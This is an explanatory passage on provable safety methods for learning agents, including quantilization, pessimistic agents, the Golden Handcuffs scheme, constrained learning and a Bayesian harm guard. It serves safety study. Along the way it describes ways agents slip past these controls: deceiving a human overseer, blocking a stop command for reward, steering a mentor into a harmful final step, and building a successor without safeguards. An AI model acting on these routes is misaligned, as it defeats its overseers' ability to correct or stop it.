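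As the cap rises, the average score improves quickly at first and then hardly at all. If the base policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its actions average 0.5 and the best fifth of them average 0.9. The best hundredth average 0.995, but choosing only from these can turn a 1 percent risk into a certainty. *When to use quantilization* explains a theorem by Taylor showing that no other method earns a higher average score under the same cap. With a cap of five, for example, quantilizing gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next best, until the probability runs out, so no other allowed distribution can score higher.

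The cap applies to every action separately, so it also prevents the kind of change that a KL penalty fails to prevent. In the heavy-tailed example, a new policy raised the chance of an extreme response from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000. A cap of five would have limited that chance to five in 10¹⁸.

Repeated use greatly weakens the protection. If a harmful plan has ten steps, and the operator has a 20 percent chance of taking each one for unrelated reasons, the operator will complete the plan by accident about once in 10 million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately, using a score that favors the plan, can complete it every time.

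Kosoy's protocol for the Hippocratic principle is meant to avoid this. The human regularly estimates the chances of success and failure over the next hour, the next day and so on, assuming no further help. On a hard task the human may expect a 60 percent risk of failing in the end, and a cap of five times that risk excludes nothing. But the risk of failing within the next hour may be only 1 percent. The AI therefore quantilizes one hour at a time and judges each plan by how optimistic the human will be when the hour ends. It might raise that optimism by deceiving the human, but Kosoy counts deception as a failure of the task, so the cap limits the chance of it to five times 1 percent, or 5 percent.

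Suppose the human has a 40 percent chance of eventual success, and an hour of the AI's help would raise it to 50 percent if nothing goes wrong. With a 5 percent risk that something does, the AI can guarantee at least 0.95 × 50, or 47.5 percent, so it should help. If the hour would raise the chance only to 42 percent, the guarantee is 39.9 percent and the AI should leave the work to the human. It has to repeat this check every hour, because twenty hours at a 5 percent risk each add up to a 64 percent chance of failure.

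The calculation depends on the human's estimate of the short-term risk. If that risk is really 10 percent, the cap allows a risk of 50 percent. Kosoy uses quantilization only to show that an AI can follow the rule and still be useful, and thinks better strategies may exist. Kosoy also accepts that the method gives up some ability. In chess, an AI that repeatedly picks lucky-looking human moves would play much better than the human, but worse than an AI that tried to win.

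### An agent that expects the worst from anything new

A quantilizer multiplies the risk of its base policy. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) instead aim to prevent an agent from being the first to cause a disaster, including disasters nobody has thought to describe. Their agent adds hypotheses about the world to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those hypotheses.

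Suppose nobody has ever deleted the servers' last backup. One hypothesis matches the true environment until the first such deletion, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until someone deletes the backup, no observation can distinguish this hypothesis from the truth, so the ratio of its probability to the truth's stays fixed at c. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the hypothesis, and deletion has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or, if every option has a worst-case value of 0, asks its mentor.

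The same reasoning works for any event that a program can recognize within a set limit on computing time and memory. If w is the prior probability of the true environment, the chance that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

If w and c are both 0.001, a limit of 1 percent requires a β of 0.99999999, so the agent has to take into account almost every hypothesis it can form. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first so that the true environment becomes more probable before the agent takes over. If w rises to 0.5, β can fall to 0.999995.

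This theorem covers acts that would raise the agent's score, which no regret bound can exclude. The server agent gained 95 points by blocking a stop command instead of obeying it. If nobody has ever blocked one, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably see no value in being the first. The protection disappears once there is a precedent. For example, if the event is defined as any disabling of the receiver, an operator who disabled it during maintenance has already set one.

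Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. The theorem requires realizability, and the agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

One of the paper's examples shows how an unprecedented event can still happen. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent learns to choose heads more often. An observer judging whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will therefore become 99 percent sure of the bias, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. By the safety theorem, a very pessimistic agent almost never makes the choice that takes the observer past 99 percent. The mentor must usually make that choice, after the agent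 has brought the observer close to that threshold. Similarly, an agent could almost fill a disk and leave an operator to save the file that fills it.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from an agent that maximizes ordinary expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could raise its rewards only slightly but could lower them to as little as −L.

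Suppose L = 1,000 and an agent earning 0.95 per step considers an untried plan that might earn 1. The plan would gain at most 0.05 per step, but if it led to a permanent reward of −1,000, the agent would lose about 1,001 per step. The plan is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance of that outcome is below about 1 in 20,000.

Whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over for that step. With L = 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of a permanent −1,000 is enough to trigger the handover. The agent's own calculation triggers it, so the operators do not have to notice a problem and send a signal.

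Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, a mentor takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and stays in control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With γ = 0.99, these periods alone put a mentor in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step, but only about 4 percent around the trillionth.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove one theorem about performance and another about safety. The performance theorem bounds the agent's regret against the best mentor. For any $\epsilon$ above zero, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are worse than the best mentor's by at least $\epsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, as it does for Mentee, so damage already done doesn't count.

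The safety theorem concerns events that a computer program can recognize from the record of actions, observations and rewards. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes a given event. If

$$L\ge 2^{K+C}$$

for a fixed constant C, the agent never causes the event while maximizing reward unless a mentor has caused it before. For the pessimistic agent this held only with high probability, and the bound depended on how probable the true environment was at the start. Here the proof uses only the agent's prior, which covers every computable environment. The performance theorem still needs the true environment to be among the hypotheses, but the safety theorem does not, which is the kind of separation Kosoy asked for.

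The power of two arises because the prior gives shorter programs more weight. A hypothesis of the form "everything continues as before until this event, then the reward is −L" loses half its weight with each extra bit needed to describe the event, so L has to double to compensate.

A larger L also gives some protection against mentors' mistakes. If L is a thousand times the minimum, mentors must have caused the event at least 36 times before the agent can cause it. Delegative reinforcement learning has no such margin.

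### What "simple" leaves out

The theorem is useful only for events with short descriptions, because the performance guarantee weakens rapidly as L grows. One term of the bound on the agent's total squared shortfall is $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. Since the shortfall at each step is at most 1, this term alone makes the bound uninformative until T exceeds about 216 L⁶, which is 2 × 10²⁰ steps for L = 1,000. If C were 0, an event with a 20-bit description would require an L of about a million. The bound would then become informative after about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, and each additional bit would multiply that number by 64.

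Twenty bits is less than three letters of text. A program that reads the agent's records and recognizes the deletion of the last backup would be far longer, and one that recognizes "something people would regret" may not exist. The program also can use only what the agent observes, so it may be unable to detect harm to an outside company. And very short programs can pick out harmless moments. For example, one can stop at step one billion, so with a large L the agent may hand over control at that step even though nothing unusual has happened.

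Ebtekar and Cohen concede that no computer can run the agent exactly, although they hope neural networks can approximate it. They add that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it won't attempt any achievement that is simple to recognize and beyond every mentor. Safety still depends on the mentors never causing a disaster themselves, even when they take over in a situation the agent created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

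### Safety limits that hold only on average

If the designers can write down what they want to avoid, they can treat it as a constraint. In a constrained problem, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping one or more other totals above set thresholds. For example, the servers' owners might require at least 20 hourly backups a day and let the agent maximize the share of requests answered.

Many guarantees for such problems add up the shortfalls over all episodes, so a surplus on one day cancels a shortfall on another. Suppose the rule requires at least 20 backups a day, and an algorithm makes 16 on odd days and 24 on even days. Its shortfalls are 4 and −4, which add up to zero, although it breaks the rule every second day. Making fewer backups leaves more capacity for requests, so on odd days the algorithm can also outperform the best policy that obeys the rule and so make up for the slower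 even days. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that such an algorithm can have zero regret on both the task and the constraint.

They count only the positive shortfalls instead. For one constraint with threshold c, and with $B_k$ as the expected total under the policy in episode k, the result is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(c-B_k,\,0)$$

which they call strong regret. The algorithm with 16 and 24 backups has a strong regret of 2,000 missed backups after 1,000 days.

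The cancellations occur in practice because a popular type of algorithm penalizes constraint violations, raising the penalty after a violation and lowering it after a day of extra caution. This makes the policy keep overshooting in both directions, so it becomes safe on average but need not be safe on a given day. Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding a reward for randomness in the policy and a term that pulls the penalty toward zero. In a small simulated problem with five states and five actions, the ordinary algorithm kept violating the constraint indefinitely, while the damped version's swings died down.

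The damped algorithm's strong regret provably grows at most as $K^{0.93}$ over K episodes, compared with $K^{0.5}$ for the weaker measure. Ignoring constants, a million episodes could include 380,000 with a shortfall of 1 or more, and the bound guarantees a share below 1 percent only after more than 10²⁸ episodes. Algorithms based on linear programming achieve $K^{0.5}$ even for strong regret, which permits only 1,000 such episodes in a million, but they are harder to scale to large problems.

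Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can be safe in every episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designers already have a cautious policy that is safe but not very good. Before each action, the algorithm adds the harm done so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking the action and following the cautious policy afterwards. If the sum reaches a set budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and harm of 6 so far, the agent may take an action with an estimated harm of 3 but not one with an estimated harm of 5.

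Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the budget in every episode, including while the agent is still learning. The proof assumes that the effects of small changes in a state or action stay within known limits, and that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate. They also report that the method outperformed earlier ones in simulated benchmarks and worked on real hardware.

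The budget limits the average harm within each episode, and the environment resets afterwards. If deleting the last backup counts as a harm of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the agent could have a 1 percent chance of deleting it at the start of each episode. Over 1,000 episodes, that allows ten deletions on average. To keep the expected total across those episodes at 0.01, the budget has to be 0.00001, and the cautious policy must be that safe too.

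### Checking each action for possible harm

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a separate guard that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and rejects it if the risk is too high. The guard needs no information about the agent's goals or regret, but it has to estimate the probability of harm under the true hypothesis even though the true hypothesis is unknown.

The bound relies on a fact that also appears in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. As a Bayesian learner gathers evidence, the probability it assigns to the true hypothesis may fall, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value w is at most δ. With probability at least 1−δ, the true hypothesis is therefore always among those whose current probability is at least δw. The guard can take the most alarming of these:

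$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid \text{truth},a)\ \le\ \max_{h:\,P_t(h)\ge\delta w}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid h,a)$$

where $P_t(h)$ is the current probability of hypothesis h and a is the proposed action.

Suppose w is 1 in 1,000 and the owners accept a δ of 1 percent. The guard considers every hypothesis with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. If one of them predicts that a routine restart will certainly destroy the database, the guard rejects the restart, although the hypothesis is almost certainly false. As evidence accumulates, the probability of such a hypothesis usually falls below the threshold, and the guard allows the restart. A hypothesis about an event that has never happened may stay above the threshold much longer, because nothing observed so far is evidence against it.

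The guard limits the risk of each action, and these risks add up. To keep the total risk over 1,000 actions at 1 percent, apart from δ, it has to reject any action with a bound above 0.001 percent. It also needs a safe default for when every action, including doing nothing, fails the test.

### What the proofs assume and what they cost

The table compares the methods by what someone must supply before the theorem applies and what the agent loses in performance.

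| Method | What the proof needs | What it limits | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | A base policy with a known, low risk | How much more likely any harm becomes | The agent does only what the base policy might do |
| Pessimistic agent | The true environment among the hypotheses, and a safe mentor | The chance of causing a recognizable event first | Good novelty is off limits, and learning has no proven rate |
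| Golden Handcuffs | A prior over all computable environments, and safe mentors | Being the first to cause a simple event | Simple good novelty is off limits, and the learning time grows as L⁶ |
| Damped constrained learning | A written constraint that some policy meets with room to spare | The number of unsafe episodes | Slow learning, with violations along the way |
| Cautious fallback policy | A written measure of harm, predictable dynamics and a safe policy | Expected harm in every episode | The cautious policy takes over whenever the estimate is too high |
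| Bayesian guard | A definition of harm, and the true environment among the hypotheses | The chance of harm from each action | Many safe actions rejected early on |

Constraints and guards suit harms that the owners can define, such as having no backups, but someone has to think of each harm in advance, as with Nayebi's ranked objectives. Quantilization, pessimism and the handcuffs can cover harms that nobody listed, but they also discourage unfamiliar actions that would help. If attackers use a method that no operator has faced, the best defense may also be something no operator has done, and these agents would be slow to use it or would leave it to a person.

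A separate safety theorem lets designers use methods they cannot analyze. Kosoy suggests that an agent could accompany each action with a formal proof of its low dangerousness. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the network that proposed the action or the one that wrote the proof. The proofs would cover only what the agent sends through its approved channel.
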